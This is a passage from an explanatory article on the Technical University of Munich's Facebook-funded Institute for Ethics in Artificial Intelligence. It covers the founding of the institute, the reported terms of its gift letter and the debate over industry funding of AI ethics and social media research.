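# The TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence and Facebook's funding

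## How the institute was founded

The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) is a research institute at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), a public university in the German state of Bavaria. Its researchers study the moral and social questions that artificial intelligence (AI) raises, such as whether algorithms treat people fairly, what happens to personal data, and who is responsible for decisions made with a machine's help. TUM founded the institute in 2019 with money from Facebook, the American social media company renamed Meta in October 2021, and the philosopher Christoph Lütge became its director. Facebook was one of the world's largest users of AI, and within days of the announcement journalists and politicians asked whether a university should take the company's money to study AI ethics.

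### The university and the director

TUM began in 1868 as the Royal Bavarian Polytechnic of Munich, according to the International Sustainable Campus Network, an association of universities. It became known for engineering and the natural sciences. In 2012 it began to build up the humanities and social sciences as well, partly with money from the Excellence Initiative, a competition in which Germany's federal and state governments gave extra funds to selected universities. TUM (2012) announced that June that it had kept its title as a "University of Excellence" and would open the Munich Center for Technology in Society (MCTS) to research the social impact of technology.

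The MCTS became the institute's first home. Sociologists, philosophers, historians and economists worked there with engineers and natural scientists on joint projects. TUM's *Munich Center for Technology in Society launches first research projects* (2013) lists the first of these, which dealt with large building and engineering schemes, technology for elderly people, water management, errors in the history of science and predictive medicine. The centre had studied technology and society for more than six years when the IEAI joined it. By January 2019 it had 58 research staff, four professorships, two leaders of junior research groups and 13 administrators. In 2021 TUM replaced the MCTS with a department of science, technology and society that built on its work, according to TUM's *The STS Department*.

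Lütge, born in 1969, trained in philosophy and business informatics. He came to TUM in August 2010 as the first holder of a new chair of business ethics. Peter Löscher, then chief executive of the engineering company Siemens, endowed the chair from his private wealth, according to TUM's *Christoph Lütge auf neuen Lehrstuhl Wirtschaftsethik berufen* (2010). Private money from the business world had therefore created Lütge's post long before it created his institute. Lütge argues for what he calls order ethics, which focuses on the institutions and rules within which firms compete.

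Lütge came to AI through his work on automated driving. According to his TUM profile, he sat on the Federal Ministry of Transport's ethics commission on automated and connected driving in 2016 and 2017, and in 2018 he joined the scientific board of AI4People, a European forum on the social effects of AI. The driving commission seems to have shaped his view of industry. In DWIH New York's *An Interview with Christoph Lütge*, he recalled that car company representatives on the commission wanted academics and government to help them with ethical problems that no single firm could solve, and he saw AI in much the same way.

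### Sandberg's announcement in Munich

Facebook came to Munich after a bad year. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users without their consent, and by January 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission was looking to impose a record fine on Facebook, according to *Sheryl Sandberg Outlines Facebook’s Plans to Regain the Public’s Trust* (Neto, 2019). In early 2017, German lawmakers were planning to make the company delete incitement to hate crimes within 24 hours or pay fines, according to Fortune (2017).

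On Sunday 20 January 2019, Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, spoke at DLD (Digital Life Design), a yearly technology conference in Munich. Much of her speech was an apology. She admitted that the company had to stop abuse faster and protect people's data better. Reuters' *Facebook backs election integrity, AI initiatives in Germany* (2019) quotes her telling the audience that Facebook was "not the same company that we were in 2016". She then announced a partnership with the Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's national cyber-security agency, to protect elections, and funding for an AI ethics institute at TUM.

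Sandberg justified the second by referring to Facebook's own products. The company already used AI to find and remove terrorist content and hate speech before users reported it, and she said it was important to keep bias out of such systems. Reporters at the conference interpreted the gift differently. Bloomberg (2019) listed it among several initiatives "aimed at winning back trust", and VentureBeat (2019) called the whole speech the company's "latest act of contrition".

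Sandberg's written account of the day, *What Kind of Internet Do We Want?* (2019), described the election partnership but did not mention TUM. *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Facebook's director of applied machine learning, gave the details. He praised TUM's standing in AI research and called Germany a leader in the debate on ethical frameworks for AI, citing the government's guidelines on autonomous driving, which came from the commission on which Lütge had sat. Quiñonero Candela also named AI4People among the groups that Facebook worked with, so the company and the future director already had at least one forum in common. Neither side's announcement explains how their talks began.

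TUM's *New Research Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* reported that Sandberg had confirmed Facebook's support to Lütge and Thomas Hofmann, then a vice president of TUM, at the conference. The word "confirmed" suggests that the two sides had agreed on it earlier. When members of the Left Party asked in parliament whether ministers had joined the talks or known of them, the federal government answered that they had not, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München* (2019).

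Facebook had joined industry groups on AI ethics, but before this gift it had never funded an academic institute devoted to the subject (Kahn, 2019, *Facebook endows AI Ethics Institute at German University TUM*). Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence of a pioneering new...*, expected the institute to be one of the largest and best funded centres of its kind.

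A company in Facebook's position invites suspicion of "ethics washing", which means using a show of concern for ethics to improve a company's image or hold off regulation. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", in which a firm advertises its care for the environment while continuing to pollute. It had entered the discussion of the institute by early February, when Virginia Dignum, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who had worked with Lütge on guidelines for AI, told universities to watch for it. Dignum did not accuse TUM, and said she knew too little about the institute to judge it, according to Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019).

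### The money

Facebook promised US$7.5 million (about €6.5 million) over five years. The dollar figure comes from Facebook and the euro figure from TUM. Official German and Bavarian papers use the euro figure. Other published figures are mostly conversions or errors. European CEO's *Facebook to help combat European election interference* and Köver (2019), in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, both give €6.6 million, which is the same sum at a slightly different exchange rate. Some accounts wrongly give €7.5 million, putting a euro sign on the dollar figure. The Belgian trade magazine Computable made the opposite mistake and wrote 6.5 million dollars.

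The press also described the funding imprecisely. Kahn's headline and the introduction to Lütge's New York interview both used the verb "endow" for Facebook's contribution. Strictly speaking, an endowment is capital that the recipient invests, spending only the returns, so it can provide income indefinitely. TUM, however, was to spend all of Facebook's money within five years.

Spread evenly over five years, the gift came to $1.5 million a year. If TUM had invested the whole sum and drawn, say, 4 per cent a year, the institute would have had $300,000 a year, but with no end date and no need to go back to the donor. The gift letter, which became public later, reportedly let Facebook stop the funding after the first instalment.

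Facebook and TUM both described the money in terms that fit a temporary arrangement. Quiñonero Candela wrote of an "initial funding grant", which left room for a second round without promising one, and said that the institute would look for further partners. TUM called the money a "financial gift", and Lütge told his New York interviewer that it "comes as a gift for research".

Facebook's contribution also falls under the broader German category of *Drittmittel*, or third-party funds, meaning research money that a university gets from outside its basic state budget. Such money can come from a public research agency, a foundation or a company, and it usually pays for a particular project or a limited period. Bavaria's science ministry used the term for Facebook's contribution in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), a collection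 of questions that members of the state parliament put to the Bavarian government.

The category determines who decides whether to accept the money. Germany's states are responsible for giving their universities an adequate basic budget, and third-party funds supplement it. The federal government told the Left Party's members that each university decides for itself, within state law, whether to take private money. It added that it was neither responsible for such decisions nor entitled to assess them.

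Facebook's contribution was small compared with public spending on AI. The federal government had set aside €500 million in its 2019 budget to strengthen its AI strategy in that year and the following ones. The contribution was still a lot of money for a single ethics institute, where research costs are mostly salaries.

### The plan and the opening

Lütge said the institute's purpose was to produce guidelines that would help society, industry and legislators recognise and answer ethical questions about AI. His examples in Facebook's announcement were people who leave traces of data on the internet or receive information that an algorithm has picked for them, the use of AI in medical treatment, and people's freedom to decide for themselves when they work with such systems. Quiñonero Candela put more weight on advice to developers, and hoped for frameworks, methods and even algorithms that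 engineers could apply. The institute's planned work also included conferences, publications and teaching.

TUM presented this as part of an existing plan to teach and research technology under the heading of "human-centered engineering", with philosophers and social scientists involved, and said that Facebook's gift would speed the plan up. The state government gave the same account. Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, had asked what the institute's research mandate was and who would work there. Long stretches of the science ministry's reply, printed in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019), match TUM's press release almost word for word. The reply is good evidence of what TUM had told the ministry, but rather weaker evidence that anyone there had looked into the matter separately.

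The ministry added that the institute would be housed within the MCTS, which would coordinate its research priorities with other parts of the university working on AI. It would have its own research staff and a managing director, but TUM was still working out the details. An international advisory board would help secure an independent research agenda. Quiñonero Candela expected its members to come from universities, civil society and industry, and Lütge said that none of them would be Facebook employees.

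Lütge told Times Higher Education that the gift would pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts. It would not fund any new permanent professorships. This suits a five-year gift, because the university would have to find another way to pay tenured professors once the money ran out. Lütge also argued that, without permanent posts to maintain, the institute would be under less pressure to win a second grant from Facebook, and so less pressure to avoid annoying the company. That argument is reasonable for the professors but less reassuring for the junior researchers, whose next contracts may well depend on new money.

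Research Professional News reported that the institute would open in February 2019, but at the end of that month the federal government still had no information about when work would begin. The institute officially opened on 7 October 2019. Hofmann, who had become president of TUM by then, gave the welcome address. Sabine Maasen, the director of the MCTS, spoke as the institute's host, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi of the University of Oxford gave one of the two keynotes.

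The other keynote speaker was Dorothee Bär, a minister of state and the federal government's commissioner for digital affairs. According to TUM (2019), Bär pointed out that machine learning already helped to choose the news people read and could spread to fields such as medical diagnosis, and she welcomed TUM's decision to take up the ethical questions. Her presence gave the institute some official approval, which the federal government's dry answers in February had not done. Lütge introduced the first research groups, whose projects ranged from self-driving cars to fake news. In its report on the event, TUM described Facebook's money as a donation "not subject to any conditions or expectations".

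## The terms of Facebook's gift and the question of control

TUM maintained from the start that Facebook's money came without conditions. In its January 2019 press release, TUM wrote that the company supported the institute "without further specifications", and by the opening in October it was ruling out even "expectations". TUM and Facebook kept the agreement confidential, so for most of 2019 the public had to rely on what they chose to disclose about what the company could ask for in return.

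### Assurances in 2019

Lütge gave the most specific account. In February 2019 he told Times Higher Education that the agreement with Facebook included "clear statements" on paper, which left the institute "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked. He said he would not have taken part otherwise. In his interview with DWIH New York he said that there were "no obligations whatsoever towards Facebook". This was a broader claim, since an institute can be free to choose its research and still owe its donor something else.

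Verena Osgyan, the Green member of the Bavarian parliament, had already asked how TUM would protect the institute's independence from its donor. In an answer the parliament printed on 24 January, four days after Sandberg's speech, the science ministry said that Facebook funded the institute "ohne Vorgaben" (without stipulations). The ministry said the institute was fully independent in its research priorities, its teaching and its choice of future partners, and ruled out any influence by Facebook.

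The Left Party's members put 16 questions to the federal government, asking among other things whether a company with Facebook's recent data scandals was a suitable partner for research on AI ethics, and what dangers outside funding posed to academic independence. In its reply, which the Deutscher Bundestag published on 28 February, the government did not directly judge Facebook's suitability. It had no information about the institute's aims or the agreement with TUM, and no systematic overview of company-funded AI research at universities. It nevertheless held that raising money from business does not call the independence of research into question, and it left the university to take its own precautions to protect academic freedom. Because the government did not know the agreement's terms, this statement of general policy can't count as a finding about the agreement.

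In July Osgyan tried again, asking the Bavarian government whether it knew the contract's contents and wording. She also asked what it thought of the cooperation now that the Federal Office of Justice was in dispute with Facebook over the Network Enforcement Act, Germany's law on illegal content on social networks. According to the reply printed by the Bayerischer Landtag, the ministry did not have the exact text of the contract but had no concerns. It said the fine the federal office had imposed on Facebook was unrelated to the matter.

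The ministry explained that a university may take research money from a company provided that the funder cannot influence the content of the research. It declared this condition met, citing what TUM had told it about the gift. In January the ministry had written "without stipulations", but it now used the firmer "ohne jede Vorgabe" (without any stipulation at all). It also described the advisory board as still to be set up, although TUM (2019) had announced on 3 June that its president had convened one. The ministry seems to have reused its January answer in stronger terms without learning anything new about the contract.

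By the autumn, two governments had answered questions about the agreement without having its text. Their answers show that TUM gave ministers the same account it gave the press, but they don't independently confirm that account.

### The gift letter

Parts of the agreement had reached the press by early January 2020. The document was reportedly titled "Facebook Unrestricted Gift Letter", and the public knows its terms only through newspaper articles. Facebook was to make a first payment of US$1.5 million, after which it could stop paying at any time without giving reasons. The letter named Lütge as the institute's director, and TUM needed Facebook's advance written approval to appoint anyone else.

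Christian Kreiß, a professor at Aalen University who has also accused TUM of becoming an extension of Facebook's marketing, criticised the contract in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, in an article titled "Ein vielsagender geheimer Vertrag mit Facebook" ("A telling secret contract with Facebook"). The title criticises both the contract's secrecy and its terms, and the criticism of its secrecy is easier to defend. Lütge had pointed to statements "on paper" as proof of the institute's freedom. If the paper was as clear as he said, publishing it would have been the easiest way to settle the argument. Companies often prefer to keep their agreements private, and a university looking for more donors has some reason to accept that, but it can't then expect outsiders to treat a secret agreement as evidence.

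Facebook's first payment was $1.5 million of the promised $7.5 million, and the other $6 million remained at the company's discretion. Since the first payment was exactly one fifth of the total, the plan may well have been for five equal yearly payments. In that case the amount still at risk would have fallen by $1.5 million with each payment. Facebook's hold on the institute would have been strongest at the beginning, when Lütge and his colleagues were choosing their first projects and hiring their first researchers.

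When the institute opened in October 2019, TUM announced a first round of six projects with total funding of about €2.3 million. Facebook's first instalment was worth about €1.3 million at the exchange rate TUM used for the whole gift. Unless another source was covering part of the total, TUM had therefore planned to spend about €1 million that Facebook was still free to withhold. This can be read as a sign of trust between the two sides, but it also means that if Facebook had stopped paying, the projects would almost immediately have been harmed by the loss of more than 40 per cent of their funding.

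The reported terms are partly compatible with what TUM and Lütge said in public. In fundraising, "unrestricted" usually means that the recipient may spend a gift as it sees fit, and nothing in the terms contradicts Lütge's statement that the institute could use the money for any research it liked. His broader claim that there were no obligations whatsoever is harder to reconcile with the letter. A university that must ask for written approval before replacing a director has an obligation to its donor, even if the obligation falls on TUM and not on the institute's researchers. TUM's phrase "not subject to any conditions or expectations" has the same problem, because the approval clause is a condition in the ordinary sense.

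### Topics, publication, appointments and payment

A donor can have a say over some parts of an institute's work and not others, but arguments about the gift often focus on whether Facebook "controlled" the institute.

The evidence on research topics favours TUM. No reported clause allowed Facebook to choose or forbid a subject, and the first projects, some of which concerned its business, do not look as a whole like a list it wrote. One group was to build mathematical models of how hate speech and fake news spread on social media. TUM noted that the platforms' own algorithms probably played an important role, and the researchers were to ask who was responsible and how the process might be monitored. Another group was to study the regulation and certification of AI software. A company trying to keep the institute on harmless subjects would hardly have welcomed either project. A third project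 was more convenient for a social network, since it treated users as the problem and could produce results a platform could use. It would test whether automated messages could persuade people who spread fake news to rethink their behaviour.

There is less evidence about publication. Two days after the announcement, the New Statesman ran an article by Oscar Williams under a headline warning experts who take money from big technology companies to beware of being gagged. The reported clauses do not give Facebook a right to read papers in advance, delay them or block them, but the public assurances did not specifically exclude such a right. The Bavarian ministry spoke of independence "in research and teaching", and Quiñonero Candela wrote only that the institute would pursue opportunities to publish. A guarantee that researchers could publish whatever they found, without showing it to Facebook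 first, would have been easy to write and would have answered Williams directly.

The letter conflicts most plainly with the assurances on appointments. Facebook and TUM had both named Lütge as the institute's head in January, but the public did not know that TUM reportedly could not replace him without the company's consent. The clause gave Facebook a veto over any successor, though not the power to install a director of its own, since TUM could presumably keep Lütge for as long as it wished. It also protected Lütge against his own university, which would have had to go to the donor before removing him, and made him the only person at the institute whose post the donor had written into the deal. None of this shows that Lütge did Facebook any favours. He held a professorship that did not depend on Facebook, and TUM had employed him for more than eight years before the gift, but an ethics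 institute should have been able to see the conflict of interest.

Facebook did, however, keep full control over whether payments continued. The Bavarian ministry's own test concerned what a funder *can* do, and a company that may withdraw 80 per cent of the promised money without explanation has a means of influencing research, whether or not it intends to use it. The ministry might have decided that the risk was acceptable, but it could not assess that risk without the contract.

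### The advisory board and TUM's codes

TUM's main answer to these worries was the advisory board. Wolfgang Herrmann, then the university's president, appointed six outside experts from engineering and the social sciences, and TUM said they would be "centrally involved" in selecting projects. Lütge had promised that no Facebook employee would sit on the board. According to IEAI's *TUM convenes advisory board of the Institute for Ethics in AI*, the university then invited scientists to submit proposals, each of which had to combine engineering with social science. An open call reviewed by outside experts is a real protection, because a donor who favoured a project would have to get it past people who had no obligation to the company.

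IEAI's *Governance* page, however, assigns decisions on research projects to a selection committee of three TUM professors: Lütge, the director whom Facebook had named in the letter; Sabine Maasen, the MCTS director; and Eugenia Conceição-Heldt, who held the chair of European and global governance. The board evaluates the institute's work and makes recommendations on its future direction, so on this description its outside experts could object to a project but not stop it. The arrangement protects the choice of projects fairly well against direct interference, mainly because Lütge could not outvote the other two professors and no reported clause concerned their positions.

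The board was independent of Facebook but not of TUM, whose president had picked its members. A university that has accepted a large gift has reasons to keep the donor happy. Cyber Valley, an AI research consortium in the Stuttgart and Tübingen region, set up a board in August 2019 to assess the ethical and social implications of its research projects. Unlike at TUM, the state's science minister appointed the members, according to Cyber Valley (2019). A minister may have political reasons for their choices, but under this arrangement the people spending the money did not choose their own advisers.

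Facebook planned to take part in the discussion. Quiñonero Candela wrote in his announcement that the company looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals" to make them "more actionable and impactful". He added that Facebook might share tools and expertise, for example on bias in algorithms. Lütge told Times Higher Education that researchers would exchange "opinions and views" with the company and with others.

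There are good reasons for such contact. Facebook's engineers knew things about large AI systems that no academic could find out from outside, and a researcher who studies fairness in algorithms without talking to the people who build them may solve the wrong problem. But Quiñonero Candela's offer to comment on "proposals" was awkward, because the comments would come while the institute was deciding what to study. He did not explain how they would reach the institute if nobody from Facebook sat on the board. The selection committee could ignore the comments, but that would be harder while Facebook could still withhold $6 million than if it had already paid.

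The Bavarian ministry also relied on TUM's internal rules, citing the Fundraising Code of Conduct in January and adding the Research Code of Conduct in July. It called both binding but did not quote any rule from either, so it is unclear from its answers what the codes would have required in this case.

A later guidance note, TUM (2022), describes in more detail how the university handles outside money. Professors who raise private funds may not accept them on the university's behalf. The central administration does that, and it expects to hear about a planned deal from the first negotiations with a possible funder, so that it can step in if a project looks problematic. The legal office checks the papers for most private research money, but donations go to the finance office with a special form. The note explains state rules of August 2020, so it can't prove what TUM did in 2019, but it does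 suggest why it matters that Facebook's payment was called a "gift". The payment came with a named director and an approval clause, which are features of a contract that a lawyer ought to look at. The rules' stated purpose is also rather narrow. They are meant to prevent corruption and to keep university staff from committing crimes such as accepting improper advantages, fraud and breach of trust, but a donor can make researchers cautious without anyone coming close to a crime.

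### Ordinary protection or a reason for caution

A defender of the letter could say that it is not unusual. Facebook was promising money over five years to an institute that did not yet exist. It had chosen to back a particular professor, and could reasonably want a say if that professor left and the university put a stranger in charge. A right to stop paying also protects a donor if the institute never gets going or the university spends the money on something else. Facebook also had a reason not to abuse that right, because if it had cut off the institute after a critical study, journalists would have reported it and the company would have lost the goodwill that the gift was supposed to bring.

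This defence explains why Facebook wanted to know who would run the institute, but not why it needed a veto over a university appointment. A right to end the funding if Lütge left would have served the same purpose. The defence also doesn't explain why Facebook should be able to stop the funding without giving reasons, since a donor worried about misuse or failure can list those grounds in the agreement. The reported clause would also have let Facebook stop because a research paper annoyed it, and nobody outside the company could have known which reason applied.

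Knowing that the next payment is uncertain could make researchers cautious, even if Facebook makes no threat and has no bad motive. Lütge argued that temporary posts would ease the pressure to please Facebook, but this applies only to the temptation to seek a second grant. Under the reported terms, the institute could lose most of the first grant, and the pressure could begin in the second year. The doctoral and postdoctoral researchers whose salaries the gift was meant to cover would have been the most exposed. They may never have seen the letter, in which case it could hardly have worried them, but Lütge, their director, presumably knew what was in it.

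This kind of caution is hard to detect from outside because there is no record of studies that nobody proposed. The reported clauses give reason to expect some caution, but the projects on hate speech and regulation suggest it was not severe, at least at the start. TUM could have reduced the risk without giving up the money by asking Facebook to state its reasons for ending the funding, or to give a year's notice so that researchers could finish their contracts. Either change would still have left Facebook with the protection a donor can fairly ask for.

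## The dispute over company-funded AI ethics

### Facebook's image and Lütge's replies

The first critics, in January 2019, knew that Facebook was funding the institute but not on what terms, so they mainly asked what the company would gain. Chris Köver of the German news site netzpolitik.org observed that media including the television news programme *Tagesschau* and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had reported Facebook's commitment to AI ethics straight after Sandberg's speech. In *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert*, Köver argued that the company had bought a fairly cheap image campaign for €6.6 million.

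Lütge hardly disputed this. He called the gift a "win-win situation", and told Times Higher Education that a company may fund research partly for its reputation if the research also helps many people, for example by making algorithms fairer or safer. He added that Facebook could not simply hand over the money and then fail to act on the institute's findings. That is a sensible standard, but no reported term of the gift required Facebook to act on them. The company also got its publicity in January 2019, long before the institute could have produced any findings.

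Kreiß, who saw TUM as an extension of Facebook's marketing, had objected to this kind of funding long before the gift. In *Gekaufte Forschung* ("Bought Research"), Kreiß (2015) called research on third-party funds a wrong turn, and his examples included a Google-funded internet institute in Berlin. Better terms would probably not have won him over. He could still be right about TUM, but he was judging the funding arrangement, not the research. The institute had been open for only about three months when he attacked the contract in *Der Tagesspiegel*.

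Other academics were milder. Alexander Filipović, who taught media ethics at the Munich School of Philosophy, had misgivings about the gift but told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that he trusted the university. Dignum's warning about ethics washing was general. Raja Chatila, who directed a robotics institute in Paris, thought it "quite legitimate and positive" for industry to invest in ethics research, but said that companies should not treat such funding as a kind of "absolution". On his view, the gift would not have reduced Facebook's obligations to its users, however good the Munich research was.

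Lütge conceded that companies sometimes fund academic guidance to help them avoid regulation, but argued that Facebook had made clear it was happy to accept government oversight. A company can say that and still fight particular rules. Lütge's own position was closer to what the critics feared. He told DWIH New York that governments should be cautious about regulating digital markets and that he favoured relying on "ethical guidelines first". Many scholars hold this view in good faith, and Lütge also thought the European Union's data protection law could become a model for other regions, an opinion that was not obviously convenient for Facebook. There is no sign that he adopted either view to please a donor, though the first might have made him more appealing to one.

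### How funding can shape research without censorship

A company can influence a field by choosing whom to fund. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this "industrial selection" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Researchers differ in their methods and opinions, and the company funds those whose work already suits it, without interfering in that work. With more money they publish more, win promotion and become editors and reviewers. Over time the field shifts toward their methods and opinions, even though nobody has changed their mind or suppressed a result. For example, drug companies once funded cardiologists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and many of these scientists became prominent because of that money.

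Nobody outside Facebook knows why it chose Lütge, and his expertise in automated driving is enough to explain the choice. But if Facebook chose him because he preferred guidelines to laws, it had no need to tell him what to write. His assurance that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked does not address this concern, because industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose views already suit it, works best when those researchers are free.

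Which questions a company funds also matters. Coca-Cola paid for research on the link between inactivity and obesity, which is real, but the research also draws attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a similar pattern in technology companies' support for studies of how to discourage users from sharing false content, since these studies focus more on users' behaviour than on the platform's design. Of the institute's first projects, the automated messages to people who spread fake news fit this pattern, but the models of hate speech do not.

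The tobacco industry went furthest in this direction. Its Council for Tobacco Research spent hundreds of millions of dollars on independent scientists and had a scientific advisory board of distinguished researchers. Yet most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and those in charge of funding, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous, as Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) recount in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. A respected board is therefore a weak safeguard if the donor can filter the proposals, but at TUM, professors chose which proposals to fund.

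The hope of future money can also make researchers careful, and Lütge's temporary posts do not remove that hope. A doctoral student in AI ethics who doesn't care about a second Facebook gift may still want a job or fellowship at a large technology company, or at a university department that depends on such a company.

A company can influence even academics it does not pay by controlling their access to data. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. They had already produced several papers when it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no indication that Facebook had done this on purpose, but outsiders had no other data to check it against.

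A larger collaboration to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election led to a public dispute. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions* (2023), Meta stressed that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence" and received no payment from the company. Meta still had to approve every experimental design, and Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project, called the arrangement "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while someone measures the pollution.

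In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the academics who worked with Meta, reject the charge that they let the company control how they coded their variables, though they agree that companies have too much power over access to data. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that the collaboration had relied on the platform's own classifiers and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the temporary measures. The critics have the better case on the measures, because journal reviewers could not allow for measures they did not know about. This doesn't show that the academics distorted their conclusions. It does make Facebook's offer to share tools and expertise with the Munich institute harder to judge, since researchers who accept such help gain knowledge they can't get elsewhere but lose some ability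 to check it.

Finally, a company can gain credibility from the academics it supports. When it announced the institute, Facebook (2019) promised "independent academic contributions" directly after describing Fairness Flow, its own tool for detecting bias in algorithms. A donor can also use honest research selectively. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*, after the election studies appeared, Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, cited them as further evidence that its platforms do little political harm, and some of the researchers objected. Rizoiu (2026), in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, called a more recent Meta-backed study "good science" but warned that platforms could use it to excuse themselves or to justify less moderation.

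### What studies of industry funding have found

Abdalla and Abdalla made the best-known early attempt to measure the extent of company funding in AI ethics. They looked up the careers of research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and picked out those who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020. Of the 33 whose funding they could establish, 19 (58 per cent) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. When they also counted doctoral funding, internships and other past employment, the number rose to 32 of 33.

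In the second result, a summer internship ten years ago counts as much as a current grant. Another 16 professors had published on ethics but gave too little information to classify. Among AI researchers in general at the same four universities, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received direct company money, which is also 58 per cent. The companies therefore do not seem to have favoured ethicists with grants. They funded a great deal of AI research, including the work of ethicists in computer science departments.

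Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that the technology companies meant to distort anything. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents, but no comparable documents existed for the technology companies' grants to universities. The nearest evidence came from leaked papers, which showed that Google had told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some of their research.

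Later studies have used larger samples. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures are far below Abdalla and Abdalla's because Gnewuch and Ruas counted only funding acknowledged in the paper itself. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. Citation rates measure how much attention work gets, so they do not show whether it is biased. Companies may simply be good at backing strong research groups.

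In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49 per cent of the articles, but a reader could have learned of a tie from only 20 per cent of them. Articles on why people share misinformation had more industry ties than average, and articles on how platforms work had fewer. The team found no such imbalance for mental health, political behaviour or social networks.

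Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that this fits the idea that companies steer attention from products to users, but they say they can't establish the cause. Companies may have changed what researchers studied, or may have supported people who were already studying it. Prominent scientists may also attract company money because they are prominent. An article counted as having company ties if one author had them, and writing a paper with a company employee was enough. But the team probably missed many ties. When they compared public records with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They say their method can also overlook unrestricted gifts, the type Facebook made to TUM, although Facebook and TUM announced theirs.

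In other industries, researchers have compared the conclusions of funded and unfunded scientists. Studies paid for by drug companies routinely report that treatments are more effective than other studies do, and scientists with tobacco money were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Neither Abdalla and Abdalla nor the two newer studies made that comparison. It would be difficult in AI ethics, where many papers argue for a principle instead of measuring an effect. Even a clear difference in conclusions would not prove that the money had changed anyone's mind. Researchers would need to know what the same people would have written without it, perhaps by following them before and after a grant.

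This distinction matters a great deal in judging a particular institute or professor, but less in judging the literature as a whole, because a company that funds only researchers who already agree with it can tilt the debate as much as one that persuades the others. The studies give good reason to ask about a donor's role, but they don't show that a given paper from Munich is biased.

### Fairness research with Amazon and internet research with Google

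In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which distributes public research money, began a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon. Each planned to provide about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Universities and non-profit organisations applied to NSF for awards of between $750,000 and $1.25 million. NSF alone chose the winners, having stated in its first call for proposals (NSF, 2019) that Amazon would play no role in the selection.

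This is a firmer separation than at TUM, where the selection committee included the director whom Facebook had named in its letter, and where Facebook hoped to comment on research proposals. Amazon staff could also meet the NSF researchers, at yearly meetings in Washington and Seattle, but only after NSF had made its selections. AIwire (2019) reported that the rule had still done little to reassure sceptics who feared that companies were gaining undue influence over standards of fairness.

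They had a point about the research questions, if not about the choice of winners. The call asked for work that would help make AI systems "readily accepted and deployed", and required every project to include some computational innovation. An applicant who wanted to argue that companies should not build a certain system at all would have struggled to meet those terms. It is less clear how firmly Amazon had committed its half of the money, but if it had withdrawn, NSF's half would presumably have remained. At TUM, by contrast, Facebook could reportedly stop the whole gift after one instalment.

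The Berlin institute that Kreiß had criticised resembles the Munich one more closely. Humboldt University, the Berlin University of the Arts and the WZB, a social science research centre, founded the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in the early 2010s with a donation from Google. According to HIIG's *Structure and organisation of the institute*, its academic directors design the research agenda, and an outside advisory council evaluates it. Google's funding company has a seat on the board that supervises HIIG's parent foundation, alongside the founding institutions and public figures. Facebook had no such seat at TUM. A visible minority seat may still be more acceptable than a private veto over the next director, since outsiders know about the seat and the other members can outvote its holder.

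HIIG describes its private donations as "non-earmarked", so the institute decides how to spend them. A donor may still be able to stop paying, as the reported terms in Munich show, and HIIG's *Financing* gives no terms for ending a donation. HIIG publishes a yearly breakdown of its funding and has found other backers, including public agencies. In October 2025 it announced €4 million from three German non-profit foundations (HIIG, 2025), and it now lists Google only under "initial funding". Google is no longer the main named donor but still has a seat on the board.

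## What the institute has researched and who has paid for it since

When Kreiß attacked the contract with Facebook in January 2020, the institute's first projects had just begun. Two of them have since produced research that outsiders can judge. One is about self-driving cars, in which Facebook had no obvious stake, and the other is about abuse on social media, which Facebook has to deal with every day.

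### Sharing risk on the road

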